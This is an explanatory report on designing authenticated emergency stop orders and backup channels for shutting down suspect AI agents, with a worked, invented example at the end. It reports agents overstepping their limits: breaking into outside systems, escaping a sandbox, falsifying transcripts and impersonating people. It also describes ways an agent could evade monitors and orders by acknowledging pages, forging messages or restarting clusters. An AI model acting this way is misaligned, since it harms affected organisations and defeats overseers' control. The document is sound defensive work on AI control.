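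The FCC's final report, *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018), concludes that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay in correcting it. Hawaii has since prepared a correction template and requires two authorised officers to sign in and approve every alert and test. If that rule also covers corrections, the need for a second officer could cause a new delay on a thinly staffed shift.

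### A valid code on a mistaken order

A valid code can prove at best where an order came from, not that the order is correct. The false alert of 1971 came from the right warning centre with the right code word. The 2018 alert came from an agency that was entitled to send it, and FEMA's system authenticated it and passed it on. FEMA officials told DHS OIG that their staff cannot tell whether a state's alert is a mistake. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee that the system also gives broadcasters and phone companies no discretion to question an alert.

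A longer code would not have helped in either case. McGinnis thinks a second officer's approval would have stopped the Hawaii alert, because only one officer believed the missile was real. The others did not, because they had heard the word "exercise". If the second person only checks the code, two people will approve a mistaken order as readily as one. In Chicago, the staff who compared "hatefulness" with their list could all have agreed that it matched.

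The second person needs to look at different evidence. In Hawaii, that person could have called back Pacific Command, which already knew there was no missile. At the company, the deputy could look at the alarm that prompted the head of security's order instead of asking her whether she is sure.

The company also needs to prepare its cancellation before it issues any order. Cancelling should require a separate set of codes, so that someone who overhears the code on a stop order cannot revoke it. The head of security and her deputy should both carry these codes, along with a short cancellation message that needs only an order number and a time filled in. The warning centre lacked the code to cancel its false alert in 1971, and Hawaii's agency had no cancellation message prepared in 2018.

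The cancellation should go out by every route the order took. McGinnis recommends this for public alerts, and it applies equally to a company whose engineers heard an order by radio and may not check their phones. Deleting the original message from a chat group is not enough, because engineers who had already read it would still have the same instructions. The sender also needs to test that cancelling works. DHS OIG reports that Monterey Park, California, meant to send a test but sent a live alert, then found that its software had no cancel function.

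Some engineers will have carried out the order by the time a cancellation arrives, so the company has to include in it whether they should leave the machines off. The company could require a new order, with its own checks, for restarting machines, and use the cancellation only to stop anyone else from switching machines off.

### What a company cannot copy

Nuclear crews train constantly for a small number of tasks. The forty engineers have other jobs and may not have looked at their challenge cards since receiving them. They will probably be more like the broadcasters of 1971, some of whom couldn't find the instructions. A company can allow for this by putting the whole procedure on the card and asking people to use it a few times a year.

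More drills also create more chances for mistakes. Both false alerts began as tests. Wiley noted that Hawaii was running an unusual number of drills without warning, while other agencies usually schedule theirs. A company can keep drill codes on a separate card, as the broadcasters kept test words on the outside of the envelope. It should never use the words "this is not a drill" in an exercise. It should also vary the time of its drills, with the supervisors' knowledge, so that staff don't learn to dismiss anything that arrives at the usual drill time.

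Nuclear orders are narrow because crews select an existing plan without having to interpret it. Emergency orders in a company are often vaguer, like the one at OpenAI to shut down copies of a model that staff first had to find. A company can still prepare numbered orders for the few actions it is most likely to need, such as "order 1: cut power to cluster B", and update them as its clusters change.

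The military can also pay for satellites, aircraft and crews on duty around the clock. Keeping two people at one post all week takes 336 hours of work, or more than eight full-time staff, without counting holidays or sick leave. Few companies will pay for that to support an order they hope never to give, which is another reason to let one engineer stop the cluster alone.

Military discipline is harder for a company to reproduce than military equipment. A crew is expected to obey a valid order without first asking others whether it is wise. An engineer may hesitate because he could lose his job over a mistaken shutdown, so the company has to promise in advance not to punish anyone who obeys an order that passed the checks. His freedom to ask questions is also useful, as it was at WTIC, provided he knows which orders to carry out before asking.

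Other organisations can easily adopt the paper parts of the system. Random letters on a card, a sealed envelope and a separate word for cancelling cost almost nothing.

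## Published plans for AI incidents

OpenAI published an action plan in August 2026, the month after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company sets a time limit for deciding whether to stop an agent, but the plan's sections on monitoring and incident response include no channel outside OpenAI's own systems for giving the order to stop. Google DeepMind and Meta seem to have published no equivalent. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic says it has built an alert tool similar to OpenAI's.

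### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI is extending the software that checks its agents' written reasoning and actions for signs of cheating, data theft or attempts to get round security controls. The company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a worrying finding. The most severe alerts, such as an agent crossing a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they "are expected to pause" the activity.

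The notification and the decision could together take an hour. That would have been fast enough on 19 July, when agents read the stored secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert. It would be too slow against malware like NotPetya, which spread across Maersk's network in seven minutes.

The rule's main benefit is that staff now need a reason to let a suspicious run continue. It might not have changed the June decision to leave a run going, though. That alert was accurate, since the agents were scanning the network, but staff seem to have thought scanning was acceptable in a hacking test. Someone who reasons the same way today could still call such an alert a false positive.

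OpenAI could close this gap with its planned severity triggers, a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a set response for each level of severity. The examples include unauthorised coordination between agents, so the message board that responders saw in June would have been enough by itself to require escalation. The company also plans to decide who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. It has not published the names or roles, and much of this work was still in progress in August.

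Under the rule in OpenAI's report, a person has to order the pause, although Fortune describes it as automatic. OpenAI is separately working on a system that would end an evaluation if the staff it pages don't respond within a short time. This is a sensible design for a suspect AI, because an agent that blocked the page would cause its own shutdown. But the agent must not be able to interfere with the system that ends the run, and in July agents gained administrator rights over a cluster.

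ISO/IEC TS 8200, a standard on controlling AI systems, also allows for automatic stops. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard requires a controller outside the AI system but doesn't assume the controller is a person. People often cannot see or interpret changes inside an AI system quickly enough to intervene.

OpenAI is also building a tool that can halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task. If every run has the right label, the tool should shorten the search for stray copies of a model, which took days in July.

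According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company is judging with hindsight. Some of the July agents also falsified their transcripts, and the person who answers a page could still decide to let the run continue.

OpenAI may have a backup channel that it prefers not to describe, since details would help an intruder. It could still have said that one exists and that staff practise using it. Without one, a responder with 30 minutes to make a decision might spend that time discussing it in a chat that the agents can read.

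### How Anthropic found its own incidents

OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests for similar behaviour. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations (the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026)). The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had left them connected.

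Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, had identified the three incidents by the next day, and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The three-day delay before the notice, which included a weekend, probably mattered little because the break-ins were already over, but it would be a long wait if an agent were still inside an organisation's systems.

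In one incident, the model realised it had reached a real target and stopped, but Anthropic learned of the break-in only from its July review. In another, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, the model reasoned that its next step would be a real attack if the internet were real, then decided that the environment was staged and continued. A company therefore can't rely on an agent to stop, or to tell anyone that it has stopped.

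Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it was still analysing these incidents and one that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported.

### What the exercises showed

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran two exercises in April and June 2025 about an AI lab that may have lost control of its system. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes the first, held alongside a conference in Washington. Participants played government bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, or foreign powers such as China. They began with ambiguous intelligence about the lab. The organisers then added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and a possible Chinese breakthrough to human-level AI.

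The players had to decide whether to believe the intelligence and how strongly to respond. One of them, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it. He also doubted that anyone could write a plan to cover every such crisis.

The Institute for Security and Technology has drawn somewhat different lessons from the exercises over time. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) concludes from them that people don't understand what losing control of an AI system could lead to. By August 2026, the Institute was citing the same exercises as evidence that monitoring and response lag well behind what current models can do. Both conclusions may be right, but a role-playing exercise is better evidence about the players than about monitoring at AI companies.

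The account of the April exercise gives no decision times and does not describe how teams sent or verified messages. If the players could walk across the room to talk, the exercise would not have shown that they lacked a safe channel, just as Rogers' drills had not.

CISA has held two exercises on AI security incidents with companies and foreign partners, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The agency planned to use the lessons in a playbook on how government and industry should work together.

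For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked AI incident playbooks third among the most cost-effective security measures. Gekker and colleagues find that existing playbooks cover data leaks fairly well but mostly leave out incidents in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. They want organisations to state in advance who may take disruptive steps. A developer might cut off outside access to a model or return to an earlier version known to be safe, while a customer might disable the software that connects the model to the customer's systems.

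Some of the researchers disclose that they would profit from this advice. Gekker works for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI companies and was one of the organisations Anthropic notified in July.

### The case for keeping the AI out

CYGNVS sells an online crisis workspace separate from a customer's own network. On 17 June 2026, a few weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, it launched a version for incidents caused by the customer's own AI. CYGNVS (2026) argues that staff in such an incident will turn to email and chat, which the AI under investigation may be able to read or influence. Its announcement quotes Patti Degnan of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who says that an AI with access to the response plans or messages "could obfuscate, evade, or manipulate". SiliconANGLE's *CYGNVS launches command center for crises caused by a company’s own AI* (2026) reports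 that Degnan's firm led a $55 million funding round for CYGNVS in 2023, so she is not an independent source.

The argument is still sound. It is the usual reason for keeping a human intruder out of the response, and it applies whichever company's product the customer buys.

CYGNVS overstates its case when it claims that the AI "cannot detect, influence or manipulate the response". Its product connects to the customer's AI systems to detect signs of failure, so a suspect system might be able to suppress or fake the signal that starts the response. An agent with access to a participant's laptop could read the separate workspace on the screen. Any agent might also notice when people start removing its permissions.

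CYGNVS also cites an OECD monitor that recorded 596 AI incidents in January 2026, three times as many as a year earlier. This is weak evidence of the need for a separate channel, because the company counts biased outputs and invented facts as AI incidents, and a team can safely discuss a chatbot's wrong answers in ordinary chat.

### An AI that already has an account

An AI agent may be in the company's chat because the company gave it access, whereas a human intruder has to steal or trick their way in. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes how his team uses Claude when the systems that test and release the company's software fail. Claude has its own service account, reads the alert channels and helps decide whether to page someone or wait until morning. When an employee opens an incident of this type, a new Slack channel appears and Claude starts work in it. Claude typically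 posts its first analysis within 15 minutes, and it wrote the first situation report in every recent incident that had one.

This is convenient for the kind of problem the engineer describes, in which some tests have stopped running. He doesn't propose using it to investigate Claude, but a company that used the same arrangement for every incident would include its agent in any investigation of that agent from the start.

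The head of security in the earlier example can look for such problems by listing the agent's ordinary jobs and asking how each could interfere with an order:

| The agent's ordinary job | What it could do to an emergency order | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code for the paging system | Delay or lose the page | A second pager on a separate service |
| Acknowledging alerts | Stop the page before a person sees it | Only people can acknowledge alerts about AI |
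| Taking meeting notes | Learn the plan | Notes on paper |
| Summarising chat | Leave out the order or change its meaning | Send the whole order to each person's phone |
| Keeping services running | Restart what people have switched off | Remove its permissions, or cut the power |

An agent could do some of this without intending to resist. If it has been told to keep cluster B running, it may treat the shutdown as another fault and repair it. The engineers might then see the cluster come back on and suspect an intruder.

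An agent could also react faster than a human intruder, who might be asleep when a message about the shutdown is sent. An agent watching the channel could react in seconds, and the eight-step move to a backup channel takes more than ten minutes, so the team can't safely mention the move in the old channel. An agent can also read every channel at once, whereas a person has to choose which one to read.

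An AI agent may not keep to the channel it is told to use. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI staff told an internal model to post its results only to Slack, but the model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could publish them on the code-sharing site GitHub.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that an agent with permitted internet access had tried to deceive a person outside its test. The agent invented online identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to approve malicious code. The maintainer recognised the attempt and refused. Seeking approval for a code change is quite different from giving an emergency order in a manager's name, but both depend on making a person believe a false identity.

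### Should an agent answer the page first?

Some engineers want AI agents to have a larger role in handling incidents. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that companies set high thresholds for alerts mainly to avoid waking engineers. An agent could investigate thousands of weak signals that people now ignore, fix what it can and page an engineer only for "something genuinely novel". Tane is building a product on this idea, so he too has a commercial interest.

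The events at OpenAI give his argument some support, because staff twice noticed the agents' message board before the leaders responsible for incidents understood why it mattered. A system that read every alert and report might have connected the two sightings, much as Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring connected several weak signals.

In Tane's design, however, the agent can also close an alert it judges to be a false alarm. If the alert concerns the agent itself or another copy of the same model, the agent has a conflict of interest. The OpenAI staff who let the June run continue had no stake in the result.

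In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) points out that AI agents need permission to change running systems in order to fix them. He expects that one day agents will meet a fault they can't handle, make it worse, and call in engineers only after several failed repairs. The engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done. Hochstein imagines them "fighting the agents", which would still be trying to help. He reports no actual case, but his scenario doesn't require the agents to be hostile or deceptive.

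Paging systems usually stop calling people once somebody acknowledges the alert. *The On-Call Runbook That Assumed a Human Would Read the Page* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, points out that an acknowledgement is supposed to mean that the incident has an owner who will see it through. If an AI agent can acknowledge the alert, the system may stop calling people before anyone knows about the problem. The agent's acknowledgement could also prevent OpenAI's planned automatic shutdown, which depends on detecting that nobody has responded.

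Tane and CYGNVS mostly address different kinds of incident. An agent can reasonably be the first responder when a database is slow, but not when the alert is about an agent. Responders may not know at first which kind of incident they are facing, as at OpenAI on 19 July. It would be safer to send any alert about credentials, permissions, monitoring tools or agents directly to a person as well as to an agent. The agent could still investigate, with permission to read but not to change anything or close the alert.

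Responders who suspect one AI system will probably still want help from another, as Hugging Face's team did with its logs. In the head of security's case, the helper should be a model from a different developer, because another copy of the suspect may share its faults. The helper should work on copies of the logs, on a machine disconnected from the company's network, and somebody should check its main findings against the original entries. If the suspect agent could write to the original logs, even an honest helper may reach the wrong conclusion.

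### Orders that leave the company

Some emergency orders have to go to people outside the company. OpenAI's plan lists notifying affected parties among the decisions that need a clear owner, but doesn't cover how recipients would know a notice was real.

Suppose the company rents cluster B from a cloud provider, and an agent has taken administrator control of the company's account. The provider normally recognises a customer by its login, so it may treat the agent's instructions as the company's. When the head of security phones to have the cluster suspended, the support desk may send a confirmation code to her work email, where the agent can read it. The desk has good reason to be careful, because anyone who could fake such a call could take the company offline.

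She and the provider can settle this when they sign the contract. The provider keeps a list of people who may order a suspension, with phone numbers that don't run through the company's systems, and it calls one of them back before acting. The contract should also define "suspend" as stopping the machines without deleting their data. Restarting the cluster or changing the list should require two people, and nobody should be able to change the list through the ordinary customer account.

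Staff at a rented data centre may never have met the head of security and may not know which machines "cluster B" refers to. They need a printed sheet that lists the numbers of the racks to switch off, the people who may order the shutdown and a phone number to call back. They also need to know whether an order by phone is enough or somebody from the company has to come to the building.

A regulator usually receives a report rather than an order, so it has more time to check the sender. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to the European Commission's AI Office under a separate code of practice. A useful report on an agent may describe its memory, tools and permissions, which would also help an attacker. Experts consulted by Pustozerova and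 colleagues warned that such reports could leak and that attackers could target the reporting system. Gekker and colleagues also want strong protection for any system for sharing incident reports. In the first hours of an incident, a company could phone an official it already knows, give only the basic facts and agree on a safe way to send the rest.

Notifying a supplier is easier when there is an established route. On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog about a flaw in Artifactory, JFrog's package store, a day after discovering that agents had taken control of the store. Software companies receive such reports regularly, and JFrog could test the flaw without trusting the sender.

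An affected company that has never dealt with the sender is the hardest to convince, particularly if the message asks the reader to open a link or log in. The sender should use the security contact on the company's website and ask only for a call back to a number the company can find for itself. The sender should also include a detail the company can check in its own records, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did by accident when they compared notes on 20 July. For example, the last few characters of a stolen access token and the time an agent used it would let the company find the matching entry without letting an eavesdropper use the token.

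The detail shows that the sender knows about the break-in, but the intruder knows about it too. An agent that had stolen the token could pose as a security team, send the same message and ask the company to install a "fix". The company can safely cancel the token at once, because this would do little harm if the warning were false, but it should call the sender back before following any other instruction.

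## Delay, reach and forgery: the channels compared

The head of security could give her stop order in at least eight ways, from walking into the machine room to sending a signed message. These differ in how long they take, how many people they reach, and how easily an intruder could listen in or forge an order. Some of the best measurements come from hospitals, which occasionally have to call doctors and nurses back to work in the middle of the night.

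### What recall drills measured

*A Randomized Trial Comparing Telephone Tree, Text Messaging, and Instant Messaging App* (Homier, Hamad and colleagues, 2018) randomly assigned 132 emergency staff at three Montreal hospitals to be contacted by phone tree, text or app, with 44 in each group. The hospitals contacted them without warning at 4 a.m. on 14 December 2017. Within 45 minutes, 41% of the phone-tree group had responded, compared with 25% of the app group and 16% of the text group. The difference between the phone tree and the text is too large to put down to chance, but the difference between the phone tree and the app may be due to chance. The app and text systems were also new to the staff, who might have done better with practice.

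Texts travel quickly, but people don't always see them. *Development of a staff recall system for mass casualty incidents* (Epstein, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2010) reports tests of a text system in a hospital department. Volunteers replied after 82 seconds on average, but in two unannounced drills only about half the staff replied. Of those who didn't, 48% had switched their phone off or didn't have it with them, and another 22% missed the message.

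Public emergency alerts do better on reach and delay. In the FCC's *September 2022 WEA Performance Exercise* (2023), 91.1% of 518 volunteers in the target areas received a test alert on their phones, and half of all respondents got it in under two minutes. However, the volunteers knew a test was coming, and a company can't send these alerts itself. *From Spoofing to Trust* (Abou Hasna, Chendeb and El Falou, 2026) found that phones also displayed forged alerts, because the broadcasts carry no authentication.

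A genuine alert can arrive damaged. After Britain's national test in September 2025, Durbin (2025) reported for the BBC that some people had received garbled text, although the government said it had broadcast the message correctly. One wrong character in a code in a company's order could make an engineer refuse to act.

Many organisations have more basic problems. *Building Resilient Communications* (2026) reports a survey by the Business Continuity Institute and Everbridge, which sells notification systems, in which 42.2% had trouble with inaccurate contact details and 39.9% with switched-off devices. Over three quarters of those with an emergency communications plan can activate it within 30 minutes, but most prefer to call their crisis team together by email, chat or text. Email and chat would be in-band for the head of security. Training is often limited as well. In *When disaster strikes*,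 a survey of head doctors at Norwegian emergency clinics, 42.9% said their staff had little training in carrying out the recall plan.

### The eight channels

The table covers the case where an intruder controls the company's accounts but not the phone network. Figures marked "est." are estimates. The ratings for interception and forgery are judgements based on the earlier cases.

| Channel | Delay | People reached | Interception | Forgery | Likely shared dependency |
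|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 10 min per floor (est.) | Everyone present (est.) | Hard | Hard, but a messenger may be deceived | Door badges |
| Printed notice | 5 min to post, then hours until everyone passes (est.) | People using that door (est.) | Easy for anyone in the building | Easy, unless staff watch the door | Office printers, door badges |
| Phone tree | 60 min for 120 people (calculated below) | Homier and colleagues: 41% within 45 min at 4 a.m. | Hard | Moderate, since one deceived caller misleads many | Phone carrier, contact list |
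| Reserved phones | 2 min per call (est.) | 5 to 20 people (est.) | Hard | Hard if the numbers are on paper | Phone carrier |
| Separate messaging service | Seconds to send (est.) | Homier and colleagues: 25% within 45 min at 4 a.m., using an app | Moderate | Moderate, through a member's account | Password resets by work email |
| Mass text | Epstein and colleagues: 82 seconds to a reply in tests | Homier and colleagues: 16% within 45 min at 4 a.m.; Epstein and colleagues: about half in drills | Moderate | Easy without a code | Phone carrier, login of the sending service |
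| Radio | Seconds (est.) | Everyone in range with a radio on (est.) | Easy from nearby | Easy from nearby without a code | Links over the company network |
| Signed message | Delay of the channel that carries it, plus 1 min to check (est.) | People on that channel who have the public key (est.) | Same as that channel | Very hard without the private key | List of public keys, signing device |

A signed message still needs one of the other channels to carry it.

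None of these channels is likely to reach forty sleeping engineers within ten minutes. At the rates Homier and colleagues measured, about six of the forty would respond to a 4 a.m. text within 45 minutes, and about sixteen to a phone tree. So the shutdown should depend only on the few people on duty, whom she can reach by reserved phone or radio. The other engineers still need the message, so that none of them restarts the cluster from home.

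The delays in the table cover only delivery. Carrying out the order can take hours longer, as it did at Maersk.

### A phone tree for 120 people

In this phone tree, each person calls three others. The head of security calls three people, who call nine, who call 27, who call 81, making 120 people on four levels. If each call takes five minutes, a person needs 15 minutes to make three calls, so the last person hears the order after 60 minutes. After the first ten minutes, only three people have had a call. If each call took one minute, the whole tree would take 12 minutes.

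Now suppose that one call in ten fails because someone is asleep or the number is wrong. If nobody covers for the missing person, everyone below them on the tree misses the order too. On average, the number of people who hear it is:

3 × 0.9 + 9 × 0.9² + 27 × 0.9³ + 81 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 83

It could be far lower on a bad night, because each of the first three people is responsible for 39 others and there is a 27% chance that at least one of the three doesn't answer.

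If the caller takes over the missing person's list, everyone gets a call and about 108 people hear the order. One missing person doesn't have to delay the last call, because the caller can make the three extra calls in the 15 minutes the missing person would have used. If two of a caller's three contacts don't answer, that part of the tree falls 15 minutes behind. The caller also needs the numbers on the missing person's list, so each card has to include more than three names.

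In UCCS's *Notification Examples* (2025), a call-tree template from a university in Colorado, callers who get no answer leave a voicemail and then send a text asking the employee to ring back. An engineer who receives such a text should ring the number on his card, not one given in the text.

Five minutes a call also depends on everyone treating the message as urgent. In a field experiment reported in *Passing crisis and emergency risk communications* (Edworthy, Hellier and colleagues, 2015), groups of four friends or relatives passed on harmless messages about things like a ballroom dance. They took nearly 12 hours on average when they could use phones, and between 35 and 50 hours when they couldn't.

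An order may also change as people pass it on. In a laboratory experiment, Edworthy and colleagues had chains of ten people pass on warnings about chemical leaks, and scored each part of the message from 0 (missing) to 2 (intact). The average was 1.13 on paper and 0.65 by phone. People on the phone added about 15 words each, twice as many as people writing on paper. In a second experiment, saying the message twice largely closed the gap between speech and writing, but when there were two pieces of advice, the second survived less well than the first.

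An engineer who hears only the first half of an order such as "Power off cluster B. Leave cluster A on" may go on to switch off cluster A, which is healthy. Callers should read the order twice, word for word, from paper, and ask the listener to write it down and read it back.

### Accepting either channel or requiring both

In a real emergency, people tend to try several channels at once. *Report on the El Paso Mass Casualty Incident Hospital Response* covers 16 hospital departments that called in extra staff. Fourteen phoned staff, 12 texted them, and 13 used at least two methods.

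Sending an order twice helps only if the recipient knows whether one copy is enough to act on. Suppose each of two channels delivers 95% of real orders, and a forger's attempt to send a false order on either channel succeeds 2% of the time. These numbers are illustrative. Suppose also that the channels fail independently and that forging one makes it no easier to forge the other.

| Rule for the recipient | Real orders delivered | False orders that succeed |
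|---|---|---|
| Use one channel | 95% | 2% |
| Act on either channel | 99.75% | 3.96% |
| Require both channels | 90.25% | 0.04% |

Acting on an order received through either channel reduces missed orders from one in 20 to one in 400, but nearly doubles a forger's chance of success. Requiring the order to arrive through both channels makes a forgery 50 times less likely to succeed, but nearly doubles the number of missed orders.

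A shared fault removes most of the benefit of acting on an order that arrives by either channel. If something disables both channels 3% of the time, the company misses about one in 30 real orders instead of one in 400. Looking for shared dependencies could therefore help more than adding a third channel with the same weakness.

The recipient's phone is one such dependency. If the text and the app in the Montreal drill had failed independently, sending both would have got a response from 37% of staff. The real figure would probably have been lower, because someone who has switched off their phone misses both messages. A radio or a colleague on site would be a better second channel.

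The forgery figures are just as fragile. If an intruder steals a card with the codes for both channels, the chance of a successful forgery is far higher than 0.04%. Each channel's codes should therefore be on a separate card, preferably held by different people.

Abou Hasna and colleagues suggest a compromise for public alerts, in which the phone compares an alert with the broadcasts of neighbouring masts and marks it as suspicious if it comes from only one source. A company could similarly tell engineers to treat an order from one channel as a warning to prepare while they look for confirmation on a second.

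### When to obey a doubtful order

An engineer has received a stop order and thinks there is a probability *p* that it is real. If he ignores it, the expected cost is *p* × M, where M is the cost of missing a real order. If he obeys it, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × F, where F is the cost of obeying a false one. Obeying is cheaper when *p* × M is greater than (1 − *p*) × F, which rearranges to:

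*p* > F / (F + M)

If a false stop costs $2 million in lost computing time and a missed stop costs $50 million, the engineer should stop the runs whenever the order has more than a 3.8% (2/52) chance of being genuine, even if he thinks it is probably a forgery.

For an order to restart the runs, the costs are roughly reversed. Obeying a false order could give the cluster back to an intruder or a dangerous agent, which might cost perhaps $50 million. Missing a real one leaves the machines idle for a few more hours, which costs perhaps $2 million. Obeying therefore makes sense only if the probability that the order is real is above 50/52, or 96.2%.

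The channels in the previous example show how many confirmations each threshold requires. A real order passes each check 95% of the time and a forged one passes 2% of the time, so passing a check multiplies the odds that the order is real by 47.5. Suppose the order arrives in a message from an unknown number, and only one in 50 such messages is real.

| Confirmations | Chance that the order is real | Stop the runs? | Restart them? |
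|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | No | No |
| One | 49% | Yes | No |
| Two | 98% | Yes | Yes |

An order to switch off security monitoring should need two confirmations as well. Waiting for the second usually does little harm if the order is real, perhaps because the monitoring software is faulty, whereas a company that obeys a false order can no longer track the intruder.

F and M will always be rough guesses, and M has to allow for real orders that turn out to be mistaken. Even if four out of five real stop orders were unnecessary and M fell to $10 million, the threshold in this example would be only 17%, and one confirmation would still be enough.

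Engineers should not have to do this arithmetic during an emergency. The company can do it beforehand and print the result on the card. An order to stop needs one confirmation, and an order to restart or to switch off monitoring needs two.

### Would easy stop orders invite sabotage?

If one confirmation is enough to stop the runs, anyone who can fake one confirmation can stop them. A dismissed employee might do this for revenge, a criminal to demand money, or an AI agent to end a run that was testing it. The threshold is also based on a fixed number of forgeries, but forgers are likely to send more orders if the first ones work. At $2 million each, 25 false stops cost as much as one missed real order.

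The company can reduce the loss from each false stop by having the engineer ring back to check the order after stopping the runs. If the callback exposes a forgery within half an hour and the runs resume from saved copies, the loss is probably well below $2 million. If each engineer has a different set of codes, a forged order also reveals whose card leaked, so a dishonest employee would risk identifying himself each time he sent one.

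A stricter rule also wouldn't help against an intruder who already controls the cluster, because he can stop the runs without sending anyone an order.

After a false stop, managers may want to demand more proof next time. An attacker could exploit this by sending a few false orders before the real attack, so that engineers hesitate when the genuine order comes. Replacing the codes and keeping the rule would be safer.

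The objection is much stronger for services that other people depend on. If cluster B also runs a hospital's software, for example, F might exceed M. The company should move that service elsewhere or require two confirmations before anyone cuts power to the cluster. Single-confirmation orders should cover only a short printed list of things that are safe to stop.

### One stop order from start to finish

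In this invented example, an AI company runs cluster B across three sites, with one engineer on duty at each. Every engineer has a radio and a printed card of challenges and replies. The head of security has the matching cards and a reserved phone.

At 02:10 on 9 June, a monitoring tool pages the security analyst on call. An agent in a training run on cluster B has created an administrator account. The analyst phones the head of security on the number on his card. By 02:16 he still cannot explain the account, so she decides to stop the cluster and writes the order on paper:

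> This is order 12, a real order from the head of security, given on 9 June at 02:16 UTC. Cut the power to cluster B now. Leave cluster A on. Keep B off until you receive a restart order.

She rings the first site at 02:17. The engineer reads out "line 4, Hotel November" from his card. She finds the line on her own card and answers "Foxtrot Charlie". She reads the order twice, and he reads it back. He cuts the power at 02:20, while she is giving the order to the second site.

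The engineer at the third site doesn't answer, because his phone has no signal in the machine room. After a minute she gives up and rings the guard desk. The guard reads the order over the site's radio, along with the next unused pair of letters from the list all the engineers hold. The engineer checks the pair against his own copy. That check is his only confirmation of the order, and he cuts the power at 02:27.

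Each engineer then rings the analyst on a printed number to acknowledge the order and give the racks' power meter reading. The second site's meter shows that one rack is still drawing power. The engineer had missed this rack, which belongs to cluster B but is on a different circuit. He switches it off at 02:31, 15 minutes after the decision and five minutes later than the head of security wanted.

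At 02:32 she uses an outside text service to tell all 40 engineers that cluster B is off and that nobody should restart it. The text includes the next letter pair. Only 13 have replied by 03:17.

At 02:40 a message from her deputy's account appears in the company chat: "Order 12 was a false alarm. Bring B back up." The engineer at the first site leaves the cluster off, because the message has no cancellation code and a restart needs two confirmations. He reports the message to the analyst, who phones the deputy and learns that he was asleep and posted nothing. The team now knows that a person or an agent can post in the chat as the deputy.

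By 10:30 the team has removed the administrator account, revoked the deputy's stolen access token and rebuilt the cluster's control servers. The head of security cancels the order with a separate code, using the phones, the radio and the text service again:

> Order 12 is cancelled, 9 June, 10:40 UTC. Do not switch anything else off. Leave cluster B as it is until you receive order 13.

The deputy reviews the evidence himself before agreeing to the restart. He and the head of security then make separate calls to each site to give order 13, each using their own codes. Two sites restart at 11:05. The deputy's call to the third doesn't connect, so its engineer, who has heard only from the head of security, waits until the deputy gets through at 11:20.

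At noon, an engineer turns on his phone after a long flight. He sees the text about order 12 and finds cluster B running. He might have cut its power again, but the next message on his screen is the cancellation, so he leaves the cluster on.
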